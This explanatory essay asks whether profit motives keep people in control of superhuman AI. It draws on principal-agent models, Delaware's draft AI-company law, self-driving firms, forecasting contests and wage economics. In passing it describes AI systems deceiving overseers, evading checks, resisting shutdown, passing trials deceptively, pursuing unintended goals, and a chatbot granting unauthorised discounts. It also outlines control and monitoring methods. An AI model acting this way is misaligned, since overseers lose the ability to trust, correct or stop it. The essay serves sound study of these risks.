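# Would economic incentives keep humans in control of AI that surpasses them?

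## What would it mean for humans to stay in control of AI?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what AI systems do, and to change or stop them. People have worried about losing this control for nearly as long as computing has existed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Companies now spend a great deal to build AI systems, and they do so for profit. Much of the present dispute is about whether the profit motive will keep these systems under human direction once they do most work better than people can.

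Suppose a parcel-delivery company in Delaware has 5,000 shareholders and five directors, all human. An AI system sets its prices, hires its drivers, signs its contracts, chooses which cities to enter and writes the reports that the directors read before each meeting. In three years the directors have approved everything the system proposed. Who controls the company?

Smaller versions of it already exist. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI system named Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is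 considering a draft law that would create an "artificial intelligence company" and test it under state supervision (Delaware General Assembly, 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*). An AI system could be the company's legally recognised manager, and the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). No legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November 2026.

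The plan's promoters present it as a way of keeping control. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Fortune, 2026), Nay, the head of an AI company, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argued that a legal identity gives the courts something to hold responsible and makes the system's conduct traceable. But Quinn notes that the draft would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which would limit who could trace that conduct. On 26 October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee in Congress asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

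### Owning, deciding and steering

Formal control is the legal right to decide what a system does, for example as owner, director or regulator. In the parcel company it belongs to people. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has a board of directors manage a corporation or direct its management, and requires every director to be a human being. It usually lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors without giving a reason. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, so a board may depend heavily on what others tell it. The draft on artificial intelligence companies goes further and would give part of the formal control to a machine.

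Ownership is different from control. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) divided the ordinary idea of ownership into an interest in the business, meaning an expectation of benefit from it, and power over it. One person often has both, but when a child owns a business that a guardian controls, the child has the interest and the guardian has the power. Means proposed that control of a large corporation belongs, for practical purposes, to whoever can actually choose the directors.

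Effective control is the practical ability to understand, redirect, correct or stop a system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in the AI literature.

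The parcel company's directors understand only what they learn from reports that the AI system writes. They can redirect the system, say by voting to leave a city, and it will probably comply. Correcting it is harder, because someone would first have to find the bad contract among its 40,000. The directors can stop it with one vote and a call to the data centre, but then nobody at the company would know where the parcels are.

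The underlying difficulty is what economists call the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. For example, a driver who hears a rattle relies on a mechanic who knows whether the gearbox needs replacing and earns more by replacing it.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned this into a model of who really decides. An owner (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) must choose one project out of several. The owner's favourite would earn her a profit *B*. She learns enough to judge the projects with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect a fraction *α* of *B*, so *α* measures how far their interests agree. When she is informed, she picks for herself. When only he is informed, she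 approves his proposal, because refusing it earns nothing and choosing blindly could bring a heavy loss. Before the cost of learning, her expected profit is

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

If *B* = 100, *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.8, the owner makes the choice herself 10% of the time, the subordinate's choice goes through 81% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. Her expected profit is 10 + 64.8 = 74.8. If she ignored him and learned no more than before, it would be 10, which is why people delegate. If *α* falls to 0.3, her expected profit drops to 34.3, and she still approves every proposal that she cannot judge. We therefore can't tell from three years of unanimous votes at the parcel company whether the AI system serves the shareholders well or badly.

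Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, and they listed overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to them. An AI system much better informed and much faster than any director would have the same effect. In the extreme case, the AI is almost certain to be informed about the available projects (*e* is close to 1) and the owner is almost certain not to be (*E* is close to 0). Her expected payoff is then about *α·B*, where *B* is her benefit from the project she would prefer and *α* is the probability that the AI's choice gives her that benefit. She has no way of her own to find out what *α* is.

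It also matters which people have control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking who has it and at what level: one person, an organised group or humanity. People can have control at one level and lack it at another. Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies so that less than $20 million was enough to control eight major American railroads with assets of over $2 billion. Most of the people who had paid for those railroads did not control them. Likewise, if a handful of executives at an AI developer could redirect the system that runs the parcel company and ten thousand others, control would rest with those few people rather than with humanity. An argument that owners will keep control of AI needs further steps, about voting,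 law or the spread of shareholding, before it applies to everyone else.

### Rich and safe without being in control

The parcel company's shareholders may not mind any of this, since they still get their dividends and nobody is hurt. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an analogy for their position from Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies, and must hire someone to run it until he grows up. He can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which of the many applicants have his interests at heart and which only appear reasonable. Even if he is lucky and his choice leaves him rich and safe, he will not be running the company.

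People could have wealth (command over goods and services) and safety (freedom from death and serious harm) without being in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the possibility that humanity permanently loses its influence over the course of civilisation, with no realistic way to restore it, while people go on living in material prosperity. Some economic arguments for optimism promise wealth or safety but not control. One is that shareholders will collect the returns on AI, which concerns only wealth. Another is that powerful AI systems would find that trading with people takes fewer resources than attacking them, which concerns safety and perhaps wealth. Either could be true in a world where people decide very little, but they would then keep what they had only as long as whoever was in control allowed it.

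### The terms, and how far AI has come

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own between instructions. For example, an agent asked to arrange a holiday compares flights, books one, and rebooks if the airline cancels. An AI worker is an AI agent together with the computing power and any robots it needs to do a person's job. An AI bookkeeper needs software and a share of a data centre, and an AI warehouse worker also needs robotic arms and wheels. Superhuman AI is an AI system that does nearly all economically useful work, including planning and management, better than the best people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is far from this, but a system that could do any hospital job, from accounting to surgery, better than the best person who ever held it would be close.

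A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its owners or users did not intend, so its *α* in the model above is low. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. Misalignment can also start in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a misaligned system can still be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

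In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. When a household burns wet wood to heat its home, for example, the neighbours breathe much of the smoke. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to wages, while the rest goes to the owners of capital. If a café has £1,000 left each day after paying its suppliers and £600 of that goes to the staff, its labour share is 60%. A country's labour share is the same calculation for all its cafés, factories and banks combined. Bengio and colleagues note that the adoption of AI may shift earnings from workers to owners, which would lower the labour share.

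By December 2026 AI had passed most people in some intellectual work, but superhuman AI in the sense used here did not yet exist. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that pace it would have more than doubled again by December.

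### Two arguments and two ways to lose control

One side expects people to stay in charge because they build, pay for and own AI systems. On this view, a machine that disobeys is a defective product, so customers avoid it, investors lose money on it and developers have good reason to fix it. Experience seems to support this. In an objection to its own argument, AI Impacts says that people do not generally lose power by having software far better than themselves, even when it makes many decisions for them.

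Others argue that the pursuit of profit would weaken human control. If AI systems decide better, faster and more cheaply than people, firms that let them decide will outperform firms that wait for a human to check, and owners will be left with only a right to receive income. Systems more capable than people might also seek money, computing power and freedom of action for themselves, since these are instrumental goals, which help with almost any other aim.

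That second argument covers two ways of losing control. In what Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI, and the decisions then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Each step may be lawful and willingly taken. Gradual disempowerment is this process on the scale of a society, where AI replaces people step by step and humans lose influence without any sudden seizure of power. In active loss of control, AI systems take control by deceiving the people who oversee them, evading their checks or resisting shutdown. Passive loss of control doesn't require AI systems to act against oversight.

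Delegating work to AI can make it easier for a misaligned system to take control. Bengio and colleagues explain that the danger from such a system depends partly on how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. Delegation tends to increase all three. The parcel company's AI system would not need to break into the bank account, because the directors gave it signing rights in the first year. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence.

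But people can delegate decisions without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that they may keep the right to overrule those decisions, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. A taxi passenger who lets the driver choose the route can still get out at the next corner. The parcel company would have a similar option if it kept a rival system ready to take over, or a few employees who could run the depots for a month while the directors looked for a replacement.

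## Why might building and funding AI keep people in charge of it?

The parcel company's directors chose their AI system because it made money. A rival system that ignored instructions, or spent the fuel budget on something else, would not have survived its trial month. The economic case for expecting people to stay in charge of AI starts from choices like this one:

1. Developers choose what to train. They decide which behaviour to reward, and they can scrap a system that turns out badly.
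2. Buyers pay for systems that follow instructions.
3. AI systems need money, chips and electricity, and the people who provide these can stop.
4. When a firm loses control of its AI system, the firm pays for it through damages, lost customers or a lost licence.
5. Obedient systems therefore sell and spread while disobedient ones disappear, and people stay in control of the AI that remains.

Nobody in this argument has to be wise or kind. A greedy carmaker still fits brakes, because nobody would buy a car without them.

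Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. Developers choose how to train a system, but they may not get the goal they intended, as the agent that kept running to the coin's old spot shows. Investors can withdraw their money, but they usually do so when profits fall, and the parcel company's profits did not fall when its directors lost control. Whether people could still withhold chips and electricity from superhuman AI depends on who runs the factories by then. The argument depends most on its last two steps, which assume that the firm that causes a failure bears the losses and that buyers can tell an obedient system from one that only looks obedient.

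### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

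Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system that can only suggest delivery routes may be very capable, but it has little power. The parcel company's system has signing rights and a bank account, so it has both. People who fear superintelligence generally assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and they try to make sure that such systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from acquiring much power. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its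 own design. For example, a bank that requires a human signature will still require one even if the software improves.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods of control that fall between relying entirely on the AI system's good goals and having a person approve every action. They reject both extremes, and they think the second would lead the person to approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful competitor. Many of the methods they prefer come from cybersecurity and safety engineering. At the parcel company, an auditor could read 200 of the 40,000 contracts each quarter. Monitoring software could alert a manager when a price doubled overnight, and a circuit breaker could halt all payments once the day's total passed a set limit. The AI system would have access only to the accounts it needed, which security engineers call least privilege. New contracts could allow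 cancellation within a month, so that a bad decision could be reversed. A simpler and more reliable AI system could monitor the main one, and the main one could refer decisions to a person when its confidence was low.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* is the chance that the owner can judge a decision for herself. These methods raise *E* for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and she leaves the rest to the system.

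Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this sort of control. They compare the change to the one in factories, where people once did manual work but now largely monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want, which is harder than it sounds, as anyone who has outsourced a software project knows. They think market forces would drive most of the change because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Firms will always be tempted to remove people and let AI systems do larger jobs from start to finish, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk of costly errors to hold firms back. That expectation is partly a guess about how much human checks cost.

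Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer to the worry about misaligned AI. A firm lets a system make important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This works for systems that fail openly, but a system that behaved well because it recognised the trial would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they expect advances in AI to improve both deception and its detection. In a later guide, they say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

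Their argument also stops short of superhuman AI. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but decline to say what comes after it, because they think that would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. If they are right, their argument applies far into the future, but if AI systems do become far more intelligent than people who use AI, it applies only until then.

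### Did careless self-driving car companies lose?

The essay's main evidence that poor control is bad for business comes from four self-driving car companies. As Narayanan and Kapoor described them in April 2025, Waymo had introduced its cars cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise had moved faster, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was about to close. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Tesla had also been aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though it was too early to tell how much this would hurt its business. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause success.

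Waymo has since grown to more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

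This mostly fits the argument. The most careful company did best, and when its cars went wrong, people could investigate them and change the software. But it's hard to credit market forces alone. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role small but helpful, and also say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. With only four companies, we can't tell whether passengers would have abandoned Cruise if regulators had done nothing.

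Driving is also an unusually easy case, because an injured pedestrian knows which car hit her and ordinary people can recognise bad driving. The parcel company's shareholders have no similar way to recognise a bad contract. Waymo's winning product also has no human driver. Passengers and regulators accepted its cars because they crashed less, so this history is better evidence that firms gain from making AI reliable than that they gain from keeping people involved in its decisions.

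### What buyers want from an AI system

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looks more closely at what people would pay for in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She describes a range of machines that all try to keep a room at 68 degrees. A thermostat is at one end, and a machine that also opens and closes the windows is further along. A system near the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to hold that temperature, including upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

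Buyers want AI that is somewhat goal-directed, because a system that works out its own steps saves them the planning. But an extremely goal-directed system is dangerous to use if its owner gets the goal even slightly wrong. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to fall somewhere in between. Such a system might act like a manager trying to make Walmart profitable, without trying to reorganise the world for Walmart's sake. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that firms would still choose AI that is more goal-directed than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm, which is an externality.

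In one future she sketched, buyers mostly wanted systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn a request into text or a picture. Demand has since moved further towards AI agents, and one agent, Luna, now runs a shop and hires its staff. Her broader point still holds, because a system can run a shop for months without wanting control of anything beyond it.

Trust also affects the price. Grace argues that an AI system is worth less if its owner can't verify what it is trying to do, even when its goals happen to be good. The Aghion and Tirole model gives an idea of how much less. Take the owner from the earlier example, who can judge projects herself 10% of the time and would earn 100 from her favourite. An AI agent is informed 90% of the time, but she can't tell whether its *α* is 0.8 or 0.3 and thinks the two equally likely. Her expected profit from using it is the average of 74.8 and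 34.3, or about 54.6. She could instead employ a man with ordinary AI tools who is informed only 70% of the time, but whose *α* she knows to be 0.8. With him she expects

10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 60.4

so she chooses the less capable employee because she trusts him. If he were informed only half the time, she would expect 46 and would choose the agent.

The agent's developer could charge more by proving that its *α* is high, which gives the developer an incentive to research alignment and ways of checking it. But raising *α* would earn the developer nothing if buyers couldn't detect the added obedience. Also, the trusted employee keeps his job only while the gap in ability is small.

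Grace gives another reason to think owners would stay more powerful than their AI systems. The systems don't draw wages, hold property or vote, so people receive the proceeds of their work and the systems don't steadily gain power. That depends on the law, and Delaware's draft on AI-managed companies would remove part of this legal barrier. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she saw no grounds for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

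### Can people who use AI keep up with it?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that computers beat people at chess mainly through speed, and that few real tasks are like chess. In many other tasks, they think, chance limits everyone's performance and skilled people are already close to the limit. They gave the example of forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

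The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments that come close to testing this. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots (AI forecasting systems) on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The questions went well beyond geopolitics. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for that tournament and five others. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

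| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments is small enough to be luck, though that doesn't prove a tie. In spring, the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true score, ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly better. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, while the bots tended to win by larger margins. The best individuals were still human. According to Wilson, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

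Bots have done better in some other contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is open to anyone, and most entrants answer only some of the questions, so a high rank can mean less than it seems. In the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people and also 33rd against the 54 of them who took part most fully.

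By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, an elite group of human forecasters, on a test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it also asked whether the leading systems were just copying prediction markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had matched the market prices it was shown almost perfectly. The company has an interest in the answer, but its point about the old human forecasts is fair, and the institute itself lists it as a caveat. The Metaculus tournaments avoid that problem by using new human forecasts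 each time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he had decided that they were close. He says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

The prediction has held up so far, but only narrowly, since bots went from far behind to roughly level in about a year. If skilled people are near the limit, the bots' scores should now stay around zero. If they aren't, the bots should pull ahead. Two tournaments with scores near zero aren't enough to show which is true. The prediction's proponents would also want people to have the best tools, since their guide says that advances in AI will often improve the human side of the comparison too. A direct test would show professionals the best bot's forecast and measure whether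 their changes improved it. In chess, as the proponents acknowledge, the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

Forecasting contests leave out much of what a manager does. The parcel company's directors need to know what would happen to profits if they entered a new city, compared with staying out. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions about a year earlier, and that in November experts still placed them below top superforecasters on these questions. People can therefore still make some contribution for now.

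But people may not keep the job even if they are as accurate as AI. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If a bot is just as accurate and answers the same afternoon, most firms will use it. They will pay for a person as well only if that person catches enough mistakes to cover the cost.

### Where the argument's own supporters make exceptions

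Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. This is a large omission, since an army can't easily wait for a rival's badly controlled weapons to fail in the market, and its own failures may kill people who aren't its customers.

They also accept that firms neglect safety when the harm falls on others. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines did this until regulators made them pay for their failures. Their recent example is social media, where critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but it is very hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product. Competition from TikTok also pushed rival companies to rely more on these algorithms. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect, and others will resemble social media. The parcel company would soon hear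 about lost parcels. But it might never hear about the asthma of a child on a street that its AI system had filled with vans, and it would have no financial reason to find out unless the law made it pay.

Their last exception is a company so large that its failure could do enormous damage before it went bankrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Competition corrects mistakes by letting careless firms fail while others carry on, as Waymo did after Cruise. If one developer's system ran the parcel company and ten thousand others, there might be no firm left that could carry on. They consider such concentration a bigger problem than AI accidents, and would rather spread powerful AI widely than leave it with a few firms.

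## How much would it pay to build AI workers?

Profit may give developers a reason to make AI obedient, but it also determines how much AI they build and how much they can spend on monitoring it. Suppose the parcel company pays its human route planners $40 an hour. If an AI worker could plan the same routes for $10 an hour, the company would want one, and its seller would want to make thousands more.

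### How an AI worker differs from a tractor

A tractor does the work of many farmhands, but someone has to drive it, and it can't design or build another tractor. So human labor stayed scarce no matter how many machines people built, and the machines mostly made an hour of human work worth more.

A human route planner takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but once a developer has trained an AI system to plan routes, adding another AI planner requires only more data-centre capacity. Each AI planner can work about 8,000 hours a year, roughly four times as many as a full-time human worker. AI workers could also help produce more AI workers by designing chips, building data centres and doing AI research.

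Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2025 that the terms "labour" and "capital" mislead people about AI workers. Both terms carry assumptions from a world without AI workers, beyond the obvious one that labour is human. People assume, for example, that capital such as an injection-moulding machine will not found a rival company. Firms would manufacture and own AI workers as they do other capital, but AI workers could start businesses and learn new trades, which until now only people have done. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) take the milder view that the old categories are essential but no longer sufficient once software prepares decisions and carries out tasks.

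Byrnes set out the economics in January 2025 in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means chips, software, electricity and robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. He starts from two principles with a lot of history behind them. First, when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new useful things to do and their work keeps its value. Second, when demand for a product such as socks quadruples, the price rises for a few weeks or months, until factories catch up and perhaps make it more cheaply than before.

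The two principles give opposite answers about the price of AI workers. If AI workers are like people, there will always be more for them to do and their price will stay high, but if they are like socks, factories will make more of them until they are cheap. Byrnes thinks the price would never settle, because firms would profit from making more AI workers when it is high and from finding new uses for them when it is low. Supply and demand would both keep growing, and he concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. He assumes for the sake of argument that law and property survive, which he doubts.

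Critics replied that the scarcest input limits how fast production can grow, and that chips, electricity and raw materials might all run short. Byrnes answered that engineers can design around a scarce part, and that the human brain shows that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a very capable computer. But redesigning the computer industry takes many steps that must happen in order, so shortages could still slow growth. The critics also noted that organisations lose efficiency to meetings and management as they grow. Byrnes answered that many firms of a sensible size could grow side by side. That works for factories, but the firms would still need to share an electricity grid.

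### A payback calculation

The following numbers are an illustration. The hardware for one AI worker costs $40,000, and electricity, maintenance and software cost $2 for every hour it runs. It works 8,000 hours a year and does work for which the parcel company used to pay $40 an hour. Each hour brings in $38 more than it costs to run, so the hardware pays for itself after

$40,000 ÷ $38 ≈ 1,053 hours

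which is about seven weeks. Over a full year it earns $304,000.

Rivals would notice. A second firm could offer the same work for $35 an hour and still do extremely well, and a third could offer it for $20. The price would stop falling when it only just covered the cost. If the hardware lasts four years, its owner needs $10,000 a year to recover the purchase price. At 10% interest, the $40,000 must also earn $4,000 a year. That comes to $14,000 a year, or $1.75 for each of the 8,000 hours, and with the running cost the price is $3.75 an hour. (If the owner pays off the loan gradually, the interest shrinks and the price is about $3.58.)

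A person who does the same work can't charge more than $3.75 an hour either, unless customers value having a human do it. At that rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns $7,500.

Real hardware prices are in the same range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion. The data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so theCAPITAL cost is about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the building. But nobody knows how many H100 equivalents an AI worker would need. The table keeps the other assumptions and adds running costs of $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent.

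| H100s' worth of computing per AI worker | Time to pay for itself at $40 an hour | Cost per hour, with interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 weeks | $4.19 |
| 4 | about 9 months | $16.75 |
| 8 | about 2 years | $33.50 |
| 10 | about 3 years | $41.88 |

At ten chips the human planner is cheaper. This may not last, because Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the 9-fold rate, a job that costs $41.88 an hour now would cost about $4.65 an hour in a year. Byrnes guesses, from the amount of calculation a human brain does, that superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour. At the chip price used here, that would require more than forty AI workers to share one chip.

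The seven-week payback is also odd, because nobody would sell hardware for $40,000 if it earned its owner $304,000 a year. With the same four-year life and 10% interest, a buyer could pay almost $870,000 and still break even, so while hardware was scarce, most of the profit would go to the chipmaker. Real chips cost closer to $50,000, which suggests that buyers don't expect one chip to replace a $40-an-hour worker for long, either because today's AI can't do the whole job or because they expect the price of the work to fall.

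Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find the same sequence in a formal model. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, computing power is scarce and earns very high returns. Investors then put all their new money into it until it earns no more than any other investment. Korinek and Suh warn that this could take a long time.

### What is left to pay for oversight

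Suppose a supervisor who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each hour of an AI worker's output. The check costs $2, which the seller hardly notices while an hour of the AI's work sells for $35. Once rivals have pushed that price down to $3.75, adding the check brings it to $5.75, and a firm that drops the check can charge about a third less.

Firms would still pay for a check that prevented more than $2 of losses an hour. But they would have a strong incentive to drop one that mainly protected other people, such as the child on the street full of vans. Society could easily afford the check, since $5.75 is only a seventh of what the work used to cost, but a firm can't if its rivals don't have to pay for it too.

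Human workers would lose bargaining power in the same process. Today, if the company's planners and drivers object to how it uses its AI system, they can stop deliveries by refusing to work. Once an AI worker can do any of their jobs for $3.75 an hour, the company can let them go. Its directors may find this convenient, but people outside the boardroom would lose one way to make the company change what it is doing.

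### Would people earn less?

A wage of $3.75 an hour would buy more than it does today, because many prices would fall as well. A sofa that takes ten hours of work and nothing else to make would cost $400 at the old wage of $40 an hour and $37.50 at the new one, so a worker could still buy it with ten hours' pay. Things that take more than work to provide, such as a flat in a crowded city, would be harder to afford.

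*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the same ceiling on wages. If a unit of computing power adds *A* to the economy's output, and replacing an hour of someone's work takes *α* units, no employer will pay that person more than *A·α* an hour. As computing power grows, the economy expands but the ceiling stays the same, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ calculations a second in 2023 and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore had between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's latest estimate, computers would match the brains' combined capacity between twelve and seventeen years after 2023. Even then, by Restrepo's formula, labour could receive up to half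 of national income. This assumes that a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, and it could need far less.

Yet Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could form a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must get at least that much from their work. He points out that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

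Korinek and Suh's model shows how much that exception can matter. They divide all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can take over harder tasks, which raises output and can raise wages, because workers are still scarce in the remaining tasks. But if machines take over tasks faster than people accumulate capital, there are soon too many workers for the tasks that remain, and wages fall.

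With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, a worker starts with 4.6 units of capital, produces about 2.1 units of output and earns about 1.4. After full automation the wage is 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. A zone without AI wouldn't help, because the rent on a unit of capital has risen from about 0.16 to 0.5. Renting the same 4.6 units would cost 2.3, more than the 2.1 the worker could produce with them.

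Their simulations give very different futures:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace, much as in the last century.
- If they take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If they take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

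If some work always remains that only people can do, the formula implies that wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and stagnate at a low level when the pace is above 18%. A fixed supply of a resource such as land or minerals makes workers worse off. Automating research helps them, because technology then improves fast enough to raise everyone's wages.

Workers have fared better in the past than in some of these simulations. The hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so it can rise while the share falls. For example, workers earn more from 50% of $130 ($65) than from 60% of $100 ($60). Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. They calculate that a further fall would raise average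 wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied, and that a 1% fall in the United States would raise wages there by about 2.4%.

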